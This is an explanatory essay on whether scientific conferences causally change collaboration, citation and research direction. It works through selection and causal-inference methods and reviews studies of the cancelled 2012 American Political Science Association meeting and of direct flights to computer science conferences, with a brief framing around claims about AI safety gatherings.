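# Do scientific conferences change collaboration and research direction? The evidence, and what it implies for claims about AI safety gatherings

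## What it means for a conference to change science, and how to measure it

A scientific conference is a meeting where researchers present recent work, question one another about it and talk between sessions. Formats vary widely. At the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association, researchers present close to 3,000 papers in parallel panels over four days. Gordon Research Conferences, a natural sciences series that Chai and Freeman (2019) studied in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, each bring 80 to 150 people to a remote site for a week. They have a single programme of talks, with informal activities in the afternoons.

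Such meetings take money and working time, and they add to carbon emissions. A single conference can account for as much as 7 per cent of a person's annual emissions, according to *Does anyone learn anything new at conferences?* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2023). Universities and funders know little about what they get in return. Hansen and Pedersen (2018) reviewed the literature in *The impact of academic events* and noted that the usual frameworks for assessing research impact leave out academic events.

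A few meetings still have a large reputation. Nicolson (2016), in *The last great unknown*, points to the 1964 assembly of the World Medical Association in Helsinki, whose delegates drew up the principles that now underlie the ethical treatment of human subjects in medical research. People also credit certain gatherings in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, with redirecting that field. These are causal claims that science would have gone differently without the meeting, which is much stronger than saying that able people attended and later did important work.

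Comparing attendees with everyone else is usually a misleading way to measure a conference's effect, because people who go to conferences tend to be more active and better connected than those who don't. They would probably have done more of whatever the conference is supposed to cause even without it.

### Four outcomes

The claim that a meeting changed science can mean at least four things, so one has to specify the change before asking whether it happened.

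A *new collaboration* occurs when two people who had not worked together write a paper or a grant application. It may be a *substitution*, replacing another collaboration that would have formed anyway. In that case, the meeting changed who works with whom but perhaps not how much work gets done. *Diffusion* is the spread of an idea to new users, which researchers usually measure by citations. *Research direction* means the topics and methods that an individual scientist works on, which analysts track through keywords, subject codes or text similarity. *Agenda change* is a lasting shift in the share of a field's people, money or papers devoted to a question.

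Evidence for one of these changes is weak evidence for the next. Two new co-authors may write about what both were already studying. A scientist can cite a talk in an introduction without changing their research. Fifty people can move into a topic while fifty others leave it, which changes the direction of many individuals without changing the field's agenda.

The outcomes can even move in opposite directions. Chai and Freeman found that Gordon conference attendees with more citation links to fellow attendees before the meeting formed fewer new collaborations with them afterwards, about 19 per cent fewer for each standard deviation of prior citations. Their later papers, however, shared about 10 per cent more subject keywords with the conference's theme. These are correlations among people who all attended, so they do not show what the meeting caused. But they do show that an analyst could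 reach opposite conclusions about who benefited most, depending on whether they used co-authorship records or keywords.

A conference might produce these changes in several ways. It might help people find collaborators. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering serendipity*, note that the difficulty of searching hinders attempts to identify suitable collaborators, and a conference puts many candidates in one building. People might also hear of work they would have missed, which de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, call "advertisement". Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, divide this into learning that a paper exists and spending fifteen minutes on a paper one had been meaning to read.

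A meeting may also improve the work itself, because authors get comments and have to organize their argument to give the talk. De Leon and McQuillin call this "maturation". In principle, researchers can distinguish it from advertisement by looking at who cites the paper. Citations gained through advertisement should come mainly from people who were at the meeting, especially those in the same session, while a better paper can attract citations from anybody.

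Finally, a conference can give a topic legitimacy. A young scientist who sees respected colleagues devote a day to a question may conclude that working on it will not ruin their career. This mechanism is probably the closest to agenda change, and it is the hardest to measure.

### The people who would have done it anyway

Comparing attendees with non-attendees can give a very misleading estimate of a workshop's effect. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 100 of them attend a workshop. Over the next two years, 30 of the 100 attendees (30 per cent) start a new collaboration, as do 90 of the 900 non-attendees (10 per cent). The workshop seems to have tripled the rate.

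But suppose many of the 100 went because they were already looking for partners, and 25 of them would have found one without the workshop. The workshop then made a difference to five people, not the twenty implied by the comparison. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people without the meeting. *Selection* is the problem that attendees already differ from non-attendees, and here it accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points. Nobody can observe the 25, so all the research designs below try to estimate it.

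Selection of this sort appears in the records of Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre in Germany that holds small, invitation-only seminars for computer scientists. *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (Staudt, Schumm and colleagues, 2013) compares people who accepted invitations with people who declined, which is fairer than comparing attendees with the whole profession. Attendees did a larger share of their joint work with one another than the absentees did, both before and after the seminars. Anyone who had only the later records would have credited the seminars with this closeness, which may have been part of why people accepted.

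Staudt and colleagues found no lasting increase in collaboration after the seminars, even for ten that they classified as attempts to launch a new area, whose invitees had worked together relatively little. But they tracked broad measures for whole groups year by year, which could easily have missed a few extra collaborations per seminar.

### Estimating what nobody observed

The best remedy is random assignment. De Leon and McQuillin describe the ideal test as one in which organisers choose the papers for a meeting at random. Few organisers would agree to that, although experimenters at Harvard Medical School did assign scientists at random to rooms at a networking event. When researchers can't run an experiment, they look for a *natural experiment*, an outside event that affects who is exposed to a meeting for reasons unrelated to their work. One example is the hurricane that led the American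 Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 meeting at less than 48 hours' notice.

Even then the people who missed the meeting need a comparison group, and the usual method is *difference-in-differences*. It compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. In the invented workshop, suppose the records also cover the two years before the meeting:

| Share starting a new collaboration | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
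|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 22% | 30% | +8 points |
| Stayed at home | 7% | 10% | +3 points |

Comparing the groups after the meeting gives a difference of 20 points. Comparing attendees with their own past gives a rise of 8 points, but some of that rise would have happened without the workshop. Subtracting the 3-point rise among people who did not attend leaves 5 points, which is the correct estimate of the workshop's effect in this example.

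The estimate is right only if the attendees' rate would also have risen by 3 points without the workshop, an assumption known as parallel trends. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with American divorce law. The national divorce rate climbed from around three per thousand people in the late 1960s to over five by 1980, as many states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole rise to the new laws. A comparison with states that kept their old laws showed a slight fall on average, not distinguishable from zero. Year-by-year estimates showed a rise for about seven years followed by a drop, so the single average had hidden two effects of opposite sign. An average could similarly hide changes in a conference's effect if its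 influence fades.

Analysts can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years, but this does not prove that they would have continued to do so. In the Dagstuhl records, invitees' productivity rose until the date of the seminar and then fell slightly, whether or not they attended, perhaps because organisers invite people at the peak of their activity. Comparing attendees with ordinary computer scientists would therefore make the seminar appear to have caused a decline.

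A subtler difficulty arises when the two groups start from different levels. Abadie and colleagues stress that the groups' trends cannot then be parallel in both proportional and absolute terms. In the table, the rate among those who stayed at home rose by 3 points, or 43 per cent. If the attendees' 22 per cent had also grown by 43 per cent without any workshop, it would have reached about 31 per cent, and the workshop would seem to have done slight harm. The same data give different estimates depending on whether we assume equal absolute or equal proportional growth, which is a strong reason to look for a comparison group that resembles the attendees from the start.

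When no outside event has kept people away, researchers can sometimes use an *instrumental variable*, something that changes attendance and, they assume, affects the outcome in no other way. Distance to the venue is a common choice. Suppose 100 researchers live near a venue and 100 similar ones live far away. Sixty of the near group and 20 of the far group attend, and 14 of the near group and 12 of the far group start a new collaboration. Living nearby raised attendance by 40 percentage points and collaboration by 2. If the extra attendance explains all of the extra collaboration, attending raises a person's chance of starting a collaboration by 2 divided by 0.4, or 5 percentage points. This estimate applies to people whose decision to attend depended on distance, and it is wrong if living near the venue helps people collaborate in some other way, for instance because several large universities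 are nearby.

The choice of method can change the estimate enormously. For scientists who had never worked with anyone else at their Gordon conference, Chai and Freeman estimated a 10.5-fold increase in collaboration with fellow attendees, but an increase of only 9.4 per cent when they used instrumental variables. They attribute the gap to selection, since people with no partners at a conference go partly to find some. That seems plausible, but their instruments included career stage as well as distance and similarity to the typical attendee, and it is hard to believe that career stage affects collaboration only through conference attendance.

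Researchers often know who had the opportunity to attend but not who took it. They can then measure an *intention-to-treat estimate*, the effect of being given the chance to meet or listen. If a talk would raise the probability of a citation by 4 percentage points among those who hear it, but only half of those with a free slot attend, the estimate for the whole group is 2 points. Teplitskiy and colleagues apply this approach to scheduling conflicts. When two talks that a person wants to hear clash, the chance of seeing either one falls, whichever the person picks. Studies of a cancelled meeting have a milder form of the same problem. Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, counted everyone named in the programmes of political science meetings, but could be confident of attendance for only 69 per cent, the people listed as sole authors, chairs or discussants. Estimates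 of this type generally understate the effect of attendance on those who attend, but they are still useful to organisers, who can only offer people the opportunity.

### Pairs, and percentages of very little

Studies of collaboration often count pairs of participants instead of people. Each *pair*, or dyad, is one possible collaboration. Each of n people can pair with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 4,007 people in the programme of the political scientists' 2009 meeting make 8,026,021 pairs.

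Very few pairs of participants later publish together. Campos and colleagues counted about 86 million pairs across eight large meetings, excluding people who had presented a paper together, and found that 3,828 of them (roughly 0.004 per cent) later published jointly. Yet 15.6 per cent of participants went on to write a paper with at least one other participant. Both figures can be true because somebody at a meeting of this size has about 4,600 possible partners, so even a very small chance with each adds up to an average of about 0.2 collaborations per person.

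So the same meeting can seem to produce many collaborations or few, depending on the unit. Pair rates also depend on size. A workshop of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs and a congress of 1,000 contains 499,500, about a hundred times as many. To match the workshop's pair rate, people at the congress would need on average about ten times as many co-authors each, which nobody has time for. Comparing the pair rates of a small workshop and a congress is therefore a poor way to judge which works better.

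When base rates are low, a large relative increase can be a small absolute one. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied talks that computer scientists had not chosen in advance but that were in the same session as one they had chosen. The chance that a person cited such a paper within two years was 0.4 per cent if they had no opportunity to see it presented and 0.9 per cent if they did. That is a relative increase of 125 per cent but an absolute increase of half a percentage point, or one more citation for every 200 opportunities to see a paper presented.

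### What publications leave out

Nearly all of these measurements rely on papers, co-authorships and citations, because those are the records that exist. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that flows of knowledge "leave no paper trail by which they may be measured and tracked", a remark Teplitskiy and colleagues quote with some sympathy. One of the 18 life scientists whom Chai and Freeman interviewed, a French epigeneticist, recalled hearing about microRNAs, small molecules that help to regulate genes, in a train station on the way to a conference. This was long before anyone had published on them, so there was no paper to cite, and the conversation need not have led to a co-authorship.

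Publication records also miss abandoned projects. *ICAConfPubs* (2026), a dataset of papers from the annual conferences of the International Communication Association, exists partly because many conference projects never reach a journal, and those with significant results or large effects are more likely to be published. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that de Leon and McQuillin could track citations for only 27 per cent of the papers for the cancelled 2012 meeting. A talk that persuades a scientist to drop a bad idea may be among the most useful things that happen at a conference, but it produces no paper to count.

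Timing is another limit. Campos and colleagues counted journal articles from two calendar years, starting between two and three years after each meeting. They reasonably excluded earlier articles, which probably reflected work already well advanced, but their count would also miss a collaboration that took six years to produce its first article.

Jobs and funding decisions may be the most serious omission for anyone interested in a field's agenda. Departments hold first job interviews at the American Political Science Association's meeting. One hire can shape what a department teaches and studies for decades without producing a joint paper between two attendees. The same is true of an official who hears a talk and opens a new line of grants. A researcher needs hiring records, grant calls, minutes and letters to find these effects.

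## A cancelled meeting: what political scientists lost in 2012

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The association had settled the programme well before the storm began to form in mid-August, and the full programme was public by the time of the cancellation. It shows who would have been in New Orleans, what they would have presented and who would have shared a session with them.

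The weather kept about 4,200 political scientists from the meeting, regardless of the quality or direction of their work. Economists at the universities of Kent and East Anglia used the cancellation to estimate how much such a meeting normally adds to co-authorship (Campos and colleagues) and citations (de Leon and McQuillin).

Both studies compare the 2012 participants with those of the association's meetings from 2009 to 2011. Their control is the annual meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association, the other very large conference in the field. It has almost the same format, covers much the same subjects, and takes place in April, so a cancellation in August could not have affected who went to it that year. The Midwest meeting is larger, with about 5,000 participants, and they had published less (an average of 1.0 articles in the previous five years, against 1.7). That gap would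 bias the comparison only if it would have changed in 2012 even without the cancellation.

### Fewer co-authors from the programme

Campos and colleagues drew their 86 million pairs from 17,467 academics named in the eight programmes. They searched for joint work in 200,000 journal articles and about 114,000 working papers on the Social Science Research Network, an online archive. They counted later journal articles, as well as working papers that appeared between one and three years after each meeting.

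The cancellation lowered the chance of writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points. That chance averaged 15.6 per cent across the eight meetings. Simple averages give a smaller fall of 1.6 points. The larger estimate comes from a regression that compares each person's record after the cancelled meeting with their record after meetings that went ahead, since many people appear in several programmes.

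A fall of 2.4 points amounts to about 100 of the 4,203 people in the 2012 programme. The estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points, which measures the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample. The true value should usually lie within about two standard errors of the estimate, which here means between 0.7 and 4.1 points, or roughly 30 to 170 people. There probably was an effect, but its size is uncertain.

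The same result appears in print as both 16 per cent and 18 per cent because the two figures have different starting points. Cancelling a meeting lowers the chance of collaboration from 15.6 to 13.2 per cent, a decrease of about 15 or 16 per cent, and holding one raises it from 13.2 to 15.6 per cent, an increase of about 18 per cent. In their April 2017 working paper, Campos and colleagues gave the decrease as 18 per cent, and they corrected this in the published article.

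They also looked at which kinds of collaboration were lost. The next table gives the changes in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last column covers only sole authors, chairs and discussants, who were the most likely to have travelled.

| Wrote with another participant who was | Average rate | Change, everyone listed | Change, likeliest travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone | 15.6% | −2.4 (0.9) | −2.4 (1.1) |
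| at the same institution | 5.8% | −0.9 (0.6) | +0.3 (0.8) |
| at a different institution | 12.1% | −2.2 (0.8) | −2.7 (1.0) |
| in the same session | 1.8% | −0.2 (0.4) | +0.1 (0.5) |
| in the same theme | 4.9% | −2.5 (0.7) | −1.2 (0.8) |
| in a different theme | 12.8% | −1.2 (0.9) | −1.9 (1.1) |
| an existing co-author | 3.4% | −0.5 (0.5) | −0.9 (0.7) |
| a new co-author | 14.1% | −1.9 (0.8) | −1.6 (1.0) |

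The clearest result is that collaboration between institutions fell in both samples, by 17 to 25 per cent depending on the specification. Collaboration among colleagues at the same institution showed no reliable change, which makes sense because they can meet without a conference.

The result is less certain for themes, the association's broad divisions, such as public opinion or international security. Among everyone listed, the chance of writing with somebody from the same theme roughly halved, and Campos and colleagues conclude that conferences mainly bring together people who already work on related topics. But among the people most likely to travel, collaborations across themes fell more than those within themes, and neither fall was statistically significant by the usual standard.

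"Lost in the Storm" also suggests that conferences help new partnerships more than existing ones. Collaboration with new co-authors fell more in absolute terms, but new co-authors are also four times as common in the records. Relative to the average rate, the falls were about 13 per cent for new co-authors and 15 per cent for existing ones. The data do not clearly show a difference between these two falls.

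So few people write with someone from their own session that the estimate for sessions is too imprecise to show that sitting in the same room makes no difference. It would be compatible with the cancellation having halved the rate of such collaborations, and even with an effect as large as the one in the Harvard networking experiment, where sharing a room raised the chance of a joint grant application by 75 per cent.

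### Seventy-six pairs, which the press turned into papers

The best-known number from this research is wrong in the form most people will have seen. In April 2017, a *Times Higher Education* news story, also called *Lost in the storm*, reported that the hurricane had prevented 76 academic papers. According to the story, the people due to attend should have produced 624 joint papers but published only 548.

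The published article counts 76 lost *pairwise collaborations*. The working paper that the story covered uses the same term, and its chart of yearly totals counts pairs. The figures of 624 and 548 fit that chart, so the mistake seems to have arisen between the working paper and the news story. The University of Kent's *Conference cancelled due to hurricane caused drop in academic output*, a press release about the published article, gives the 16 per cent correctly but then describes the hurricane as reducing the number of papers.

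The number of pairs can differ from the number of papers. An article by three participants counts as three pairs, and one by four counts as six, but two people who write five articles together count as one pair. Most importantly, a lost pair need not mean a lost paper, because each of the two may have written with someone else instead.

The count of 76 pairs is rough because it comes from a simple comparison of averages. When Campos and colleagues controlled for characteristics of each pair, such as whether the two had worked together before, the chance of a collaboration fell by 0.74 per 100,000 pairs. Across the 8.8 million eligible pairs in the 2012 programme, that is about 65 lost collaborations, with a plausible range from roughly zero to 130.

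### Did political science lose any research?

Campos and colleagues tested whether the missing collaborations meant less research by counting everything participants published in the journals the study covered, whoever the co-authors were. They detected no fall. The estimated change was −0.010 papers per person, with a standard error of 0.021.

Within this total, papers with somebody from the programme fell by 0.024 per person, while papers with co-authors from outside it rose by 0.018. The number of new co-authors did not fall either, although fewer of them came from the programme. These results suggest *substitution*, meaning that people who did not meet a partner in New Orleans found one elsewhere.

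I would not call substitution proven, since neither the fall of 0.024 nor the rise of 0.018 is clearly different from zero.

The range around the total is also wide. Participants had published about 1.3 articles in the previous five years, or roughly half an article every two years, and the estimate is consistent with a loss of up to a tenth of that. The evidence does rule out a large drop in output.

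The cancellation may have led to joint work appearing in lower-ranked journals. Among the 3,828 pairs who published together after any of the eight meetings, those from the cancelled one published in journals ranked about five places lower on a list of 149, and were 9 percentage points less likely to reach a journal in the top quarter. But this comparison covers only pairs who did publish together, and the pairs who form without a meeting are probably different people from those who form with one. It therefore doesn't show that any given pair would have placed its article five places higher had the meeting gone ahead.

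A second calculation avoids the problem by including all 86 million pairs, whether or not they published. The chance of a joint article fell by 0.58 per 100,000 pairs, and the chance of one in a top-quarter journal fell by 0.66. So almost all the missing joint articles would have appeared in top-quarter journals. The 2017 working paper found no significant fall of this kind, but its estimates for the four quarters do not add up to its total, whereas the published estimates do.

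De Leon and McQuillin, summarising the collaboration results, report that participants did not produce fewer papers, even after adjusting for quality. Articles that participants wrote with one another did worse, but there is no sign that the hurricane lowered the quality of participants' work as a whole.

Campos and colleagues considered two explanations for the difference in journals. Conferences might help people find better-suited partners, or they might let existing partners improve their work face to face. To test the second explanation, they compared co-authored conference papers that had at least two authors very likely to attend with those that had only one. If meeting in person mattered, the cancellation should have hurt the first group more. They found no difference, but the test was weak because only 206 of these papers had appeared in a journal.

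To examine the first explanation, Campos and colleagues measured *clustering*, the tendency of a person's co-authors to have written with one another. High clustering means that people work in cliques. Clustering fell over time in every group of participants, but among the American association's participants it fell by only 0.030 after the cancelled meeting, compared with 0.047, 0.040 and 0.039 after the three earlier ones. Campos and colleagues infer that conferences help people find partners outside their clique.

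The comparison with the Midwest meeting makes this less convincing. The falls there from 2009 to 2012 were 0.025, 0.022, 0.043 and 0.031. Between 2011 and 2012 the fall shrank slightly more at the Midwest meeting, which went ahead, than at the cancelled one, so the result depends on the 2009 and 2010 meetings. With statistical controls, and excluding people who were in both programmes in the same year, clustering was 0.021 higher after the cancellation (standard error 0.010). This gives only a little support to the idea of better matching.

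### Fewer papers that anyone cited

De Leon and McQuillin studied what happened to the papers themselves. They collected 29,142 papers from the eight programmes, but their citation results use only 15,144, made up of all the papers from the American association's meetings and a random fifth of those from the Midwest. They searched for each paper on Google Scholar two and four years after the 2012 meetings.

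Only 7.1 per cent of the papers for the cancelled meeting had been cited after two years, and 14.5 per cent after four. De Leon and McQuillin's main estimates are that the cancellation lowered a paper's chance of being cited by 3.3 percentage points after two years and 5.7 after four, which implies that presenting a paper raises that chance by about 40 per cent.

The estimates vary a good deal with the method. The table below gives the change in the chance of at least one citation, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

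| Comparison | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| All papers, no controls | −3.9 (1.9) | −6.6 (2.8) |
| Controls for the paper and the authors' institution | −3.3 (1.9) | −5.7 (2.8) |
| Papers by the same author at different meetings | −8.2 (2.6) | −9.1 (3.6) |
| Without papers listed at both conferences | −2.8 (1.9) | −5.8 (2.9) |
| Only papers with a close match at the other conference | −3.9 (2.7) | −4.7 (3.6) |
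| Close matches, same author | −12.7 (4.4) | −8.8 (5.6) |

Every estimate is negative, which supports the finding of a loss, but they range from 3 to 13 points after two years, and several are less than two standard errors from zero. Comparisons of work by the same author give the largest effects. De Leon and McQuillin think this may be because the 2012 programme happened to include authors whose work attracts more citations, which would have hidden part of the loss in the simpler comparisons.

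The estimates also shrank between versions. In an earlier working paper, de Leon and McQuillin found an effect of five points within two years and 15 to 17 additional downloads per paper. The published article reports three points and four to seven additional downloads.

The conference mainly affects whether a paper gets noticed at all. De Leon and McQuillin found no reliable change in a paper's chance of having five or more citations after four years, or ten or more. They also detected no change in the average number of citations, though that average is hard to estimate because a few very successful papers dominate it. These results are consistent with the conference rescuing some papers from obscurity, but they offer no evidence that it creates influential ones.

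### Better papers or better-known papers?

A conference could help a paper through advertisement (an audience learns of it) and maturation (its author improves or finishes it). The cancellation removed only part of each effect. The association had mailed printed programmes to all participants, so they could still discover one another's titles. The notice was so short that most authors must already have prepared their talks, so they kept any benefit of doing so.

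One piece of evidence for maturation is that, two years after the cancelled meeting, its papers were about 6 percentage points less likely to be on Google Scholar. The average for all the papers was 27 per cent. Some authors seem to have dropped their projects, or at least not posted them, when they lost the chance to present.

De Leon and McQuillin also looked at who cited the papers, which should help to separate maturation from advertisement. In comparisons within the same author, the cancellation reduced the chance of a citation from another participant by 5.3 percentage points and from an outsider by 7.6. Each drop is a little under half of the corresponding average rate, so the proportional effect was similar for both groups. This favours maturation but doesn't exclude advertisement, since somebody who hears a talk may mention it to colleagues who did not attend. A paper that never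 appears online also cannot gain much from either.

The cancellation reduced the chance that someone scheduled for the same session would cite a paper by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the average rate of 2.1 per cent. These citations are rare and the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.3 points, but it suggests that giving a talk draws the audience's attention to the paper.

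De Leon and McQuillin conclude that less prominent authors gain most from conferences, mainly through maturation, but they perhaps read too much into the difference by seniority. After four years, the chance of a citation had fallen by 6.5 points (standard error 3.4) for authors with no previous publications and by 5.4 points (standard error 6.9) for those with more than two. These losses are almost equal, and the estimate for senior authors is too imprecise to show that they gained less.

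The difference by institution is larger. Papers from outside the top 100 institutions lost 8.9 points, while those from the top ten gained 12.4. But the gain has a standard error of 9.5, and it would be odd if a cancelled conference had helped people at those institutions so much.

The evidence on advertisement is firmer. Authors with more than two publications became 6.0 points less likely to receive a citation from someone in their own session, with a standard error of 2.4. For authors with no publications, the estimate was slightly positive. The gap between the two groups is hard to attribute to chance. Established researchers may present better papers, or audiences may pay more attention to names they know.

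De Leon and McQuillin also examined sessions that included a "star", defined as someone in the top 2.5 per cent by citations. The loss was largest, at 15 points, in sessions where one star presented and another was chair or discussant, compared with 9 points in sessions with no star. They suggest that good comments from stars explain the difference, but for most outcomes the gap between the two kinds of session could be due to chance.

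De Leon and McQuillin expect advertisement to matter more at conferences with no discussants and more experienced participants. The American association assigns discussants to comment on the papers, and nearly half of the papers at its meetings come from people who have not published before.

### How much one hurricane can prove

Both studies calculate standard errors as if each participant or paper were a separate piece of evidence, but there was only one hurricane. The estimates would also include the effect of anything else unusual about the 2012 meeting. Three earlier years are too few to show how much the gap between the two conferences varies without a cancellation. In the clustering figures, that gap shifted by 0.022 between 2010 and 2011, when both meetings went ahead, but by only 0.002 between 2011 and 2012, when one was cancelled.

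Both studies check whether the people or papers in the two series changed in different ways in 2012, and mostly they did not. In one exception, reported in the collaboration working paper, the share of participants without any publications rose by 3 percentage points at the American association's meeting relative to the Midwest meeting. Because such people have fewer co-authors, this rise could be mistaken for an effect of the cancellation. Comparing each person with their own record at other meetings should remove most of this problem.

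The citation study depends on a stronger assumption. De Leon and McQuillin counted citations to all the papers on the same dates, so at the first count the 2009 papers had been out for five years and the 2012 papers for only two. To allow for this, they assume that the citation gap between the two conferences follows a straight line over the years, and they measure how far 2012 departs from it. The line is based on three earlier meetings. If the true path is curved, as it might well be when papers gain citations quickly at first and slowly later, they will mistake some of the curve for an effect of the hurricane.

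Many people go to both conferences. Two people who missed each other in New Orleans may have met at the Midwest meeting in April, which would make the cancellation look less harmful than it was. Or they may have turned to their April contacts for co-authors instead, which would raise the control group's rate and make the cancellation look more harmful. When Campos and colleagues left out people who attended both, the fall in collaboration was 2.8 points, from a lower average rate of 10.3 per cent, so the finding does not seem to depend on this overlap.

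The cancellation also removed the job interviews that departments hold at the meeting. Some candidates might therefore have taken less suitable jobs or left academia, and then coauthored less with other participants. The same share of candidates found academic posts that year as in the years before and after, though slightly fewer got faculty jobs and slightly more got temporary research posts. Campos and colleagues also found no clear change in later publication among people who had never published before. So hiring probably does not explain the results, but the studies cannot separate the value of the talks from that of everything else at the meeting.

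The estimates include listed authors who never travelled, which should dilute the measured effect. The dilution seems modest, though, because collaboration fell by the same 2.4 points among the authors most likely to travel, from a slightly lower average rate.

Some academics also boycotted the meeting. Beforehand, 1,109 had signed a petition against holding it in Louisiana because the state refused to recognise same-sex marriages. About half of them appear in the data, and only 30 registered for 2012. De Leon and McQuillin found no sign that the others went to the Midwest meeting instead, or that their publication records differed from those of other participants.

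The boycott could still have distorted the result, because the collaboration study counts only co-authors who are in the same programme. If the boycott kept people's usual partners out, the measured rate would fall even without a hurricane. According to the working paper, though, participants in 2012 had as many former co-authors in the programme as one would expect from the other meetings, so the boycott is unlikely to have caused the drop.

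The papers were harder to trace than the people. De Leon and McQuillin accepted a match only if the authors were identical and more than half of the title's five-letter fragments reappeared. Research assistants checked a sample and judged 96.6 per cent of the matches correct. But unmatched papers counted as having no citations, and some of them must have appeared later under a new title or with an additional author. If a conference encourages such changes, the method understates its effect.

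All these estimates measure the effect of losing one meeting in an annual series. Most of the participants had been to other meetings and could go to the next one, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if the series did not exist, or of what a one-off gathering would do.

Neither study measured whether the cancellation changed what people researched. Campos and colleagues used the programme's themes to classify pairs as having related or unrelated interests, but they did not check whether anyone later moved to a different theme. De Leon and McQuillin counted citations without looking at what the citing papers were about. If attending the New Orleans meeting would have led a political scientist to take up a new subject alone, neither set of results would show that loss.

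## Travel costs, moved venues and closed borders

The hurricane cancelled an entire meeting for everyone. Other outside events have made it easier or harder for particular scientists to meet, including new air routes, asbestos removal, a change in visa rules and a world war. Researchers who studied these events often measured research topics as well as co-authorship, so their results also provide evidence about research direction.

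But most of these events changed contact between scientists in general, not just at conferences. Only the study of direct flights to conference cities separates attending a conference from learning about the same work in other ways.

### Direct flights to the venue

Baruffaldi and Poege (2024), in *Like Stars*, asked whether firms use research more when scientists present it at conferences the firms take part in. They collected the proceedings of 6,846 computer science conferences from 1996 to 2010, along with the patents and papers of the 4,800 firms that contributed papers or sponsorship. When a firm's patent cites a conference paper, that is a sign that the firm used the research.

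Firms go to conferences on subjects they already work on, and would cite many of the papers anyway. Baruffaldi and Poege therefore paired each firm with papers from a conference it took part in and from up to two similar conferences that year that it did not. They then used direct flights as an instrumental variable, because scientists are more likely to choose the firm's conference over a similar one elsewhere if they have a direct flight to it. In 2009, for example, Facebook took part in the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Vancouver. A team from the San Francisco region, which had a direct flight to Vancouver, presented there, while a team from the Xiamen region, which had none, presented at a computer vision conference in Kyoto.

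A direct flight made a paper 6.9 percentage points more likely to be at the same conference as the firm. When the paper was there, rather than at a similar conference without the firm, the firm was 0.30 points more likely to cite it in a patent within five years. The average rate was only 0.17 per cent, so this is another large relative effect that is small in absolute terms. Multiplying the two effects gives about 0.02 points, so a direct flight led to about one more citing firm for every 5,000 firm-paper pairs.

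The next table gives the effects on what firms did in the five years after the conference, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| The firm | Average rate | Effect of being at the same conference |
|---|---|---|
| cited the paper in a patent | 0.17% | +0.30 (0.12) |
| cited the paper in its own research | 0.46% | +0.66 (0.17) |
| cited the authors' earlier work in a patent | 5.26% | +2.75 (0.89) |
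| cited the authors' earlier work in its own research | 8.78% | +5.48 (1.35) |
| published with one of the authors | 2.66% | +1.66 (0.49) |
| hired one of the authors | 0.60% | +0.18 (0.19) |

Firms drew on the authors' earlier work as well as the paper presented. Baruffaldi and Poege take this to mean that a conference does more than give firms early news of results, because the older work was already public. The effect on older work is larger in percentage points, but authors usually have several older papers to cite. Relative to the average rate, the effect is two to three times as large for the new paper as for older work, so early news may still be much of what firms gain.

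Firms' later papers also became closer in wording to papers from their own conference, by 1.9 points on a similarity scale that averaged 10.0. This is direct evidence that a conference can affect research direction. But the result is for firms as a whole, and a firm's output can shift because it starts publishing with people its staff met there, even if none of its existing scientists change topic.

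Colleagues who stayed at home also seem to have learned something. Citations from firm scientists who had papers at the conference rose by 0.54 points, and citations from their colleagues rose by 0.24 points.

### Which firms gain

Simply being present made little difference to a firm's patent citations, but the effect grew with the firm's involvement in the conference. The estimated effect was 0.01 points for firms with one paper and no sponsorship, and 0.36 for firms that only sponsored, with a standard error almost as large. It was 0.87 for firms with two to four papers, 1.97 for those with five or more, and 2.98 for those that both presented and sponsored. Heavily involved firms cite more science anyway, but the effect rises faster than their average citation rate. The pattern also holds among the 50 firms with the most scientists, so company size alone does not explain it.

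The effect was stronger when the firm employed more scientists or already did similar research, and when the paper's authors were more productive. It was weaker for teams with more women. Baruffaldi and Poege conclude that reputation determines who learns from whom at a conference, so prominent firms and scientists gain most. This fits one of the firmer results from the cancelled political science meeting, that established authors lost the most citations from their own session.

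A firm might not get these benefits by paying for sponsorship. The flights influence where other scientists go, but the firm decides how many papers to send. A firm with five papers at a conference probably has a team ready to use what it hears, and Baruffaldi and Poege say they cannot treat these differences between firms as causal.

The main estimate is valid only if a direct flight has no effect other than bringing the paper to the firm's conference. Cities with good connections to the venue might also have good connections to the firm, so Baruffaldi and Poege control for every combination of firm and author's region. A smaller problem remains because the same flight also brings other people from the author's region, who could mention the work even if the author had gone elsewhere.

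The size of the effect is also uncertain. The estimate rises from 0.30 points to 0.73 with controls for the distance between the authors and the venue. Allowing for correlation among citations by the same firm raises the standard error from 0.12 to 0.17, and the effect on patents is then no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. The effects on the firm's own research and on collaboration remain significant.

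A simple comparison that doesn't use flights as an instrument gives only 0.12 points, less than half the estimate with them. At the Gordon conferences, using instruments had the opposite result and made the estimated effect much smaller. One explanation Baruffaldi and Poege offer is that scientists who avoid awkward journeys are hard to meet anywhere else, so meeting them matters more. If so, 0.30 points would be too high for the typical paper.

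### When a meeting changes city

In Baruffaldi and Poege's data, 79.6 per cent of computer science conferences took place somewhere different from the year before. Baruffaldi and Poege compare conferences within the same series, so much of the variation in direct flights comes from organisers moving a series between cities, which puts it within easy reach of different scientists each time. Their results therefore imply that the choice of host city affects whose work the participating firms take up.

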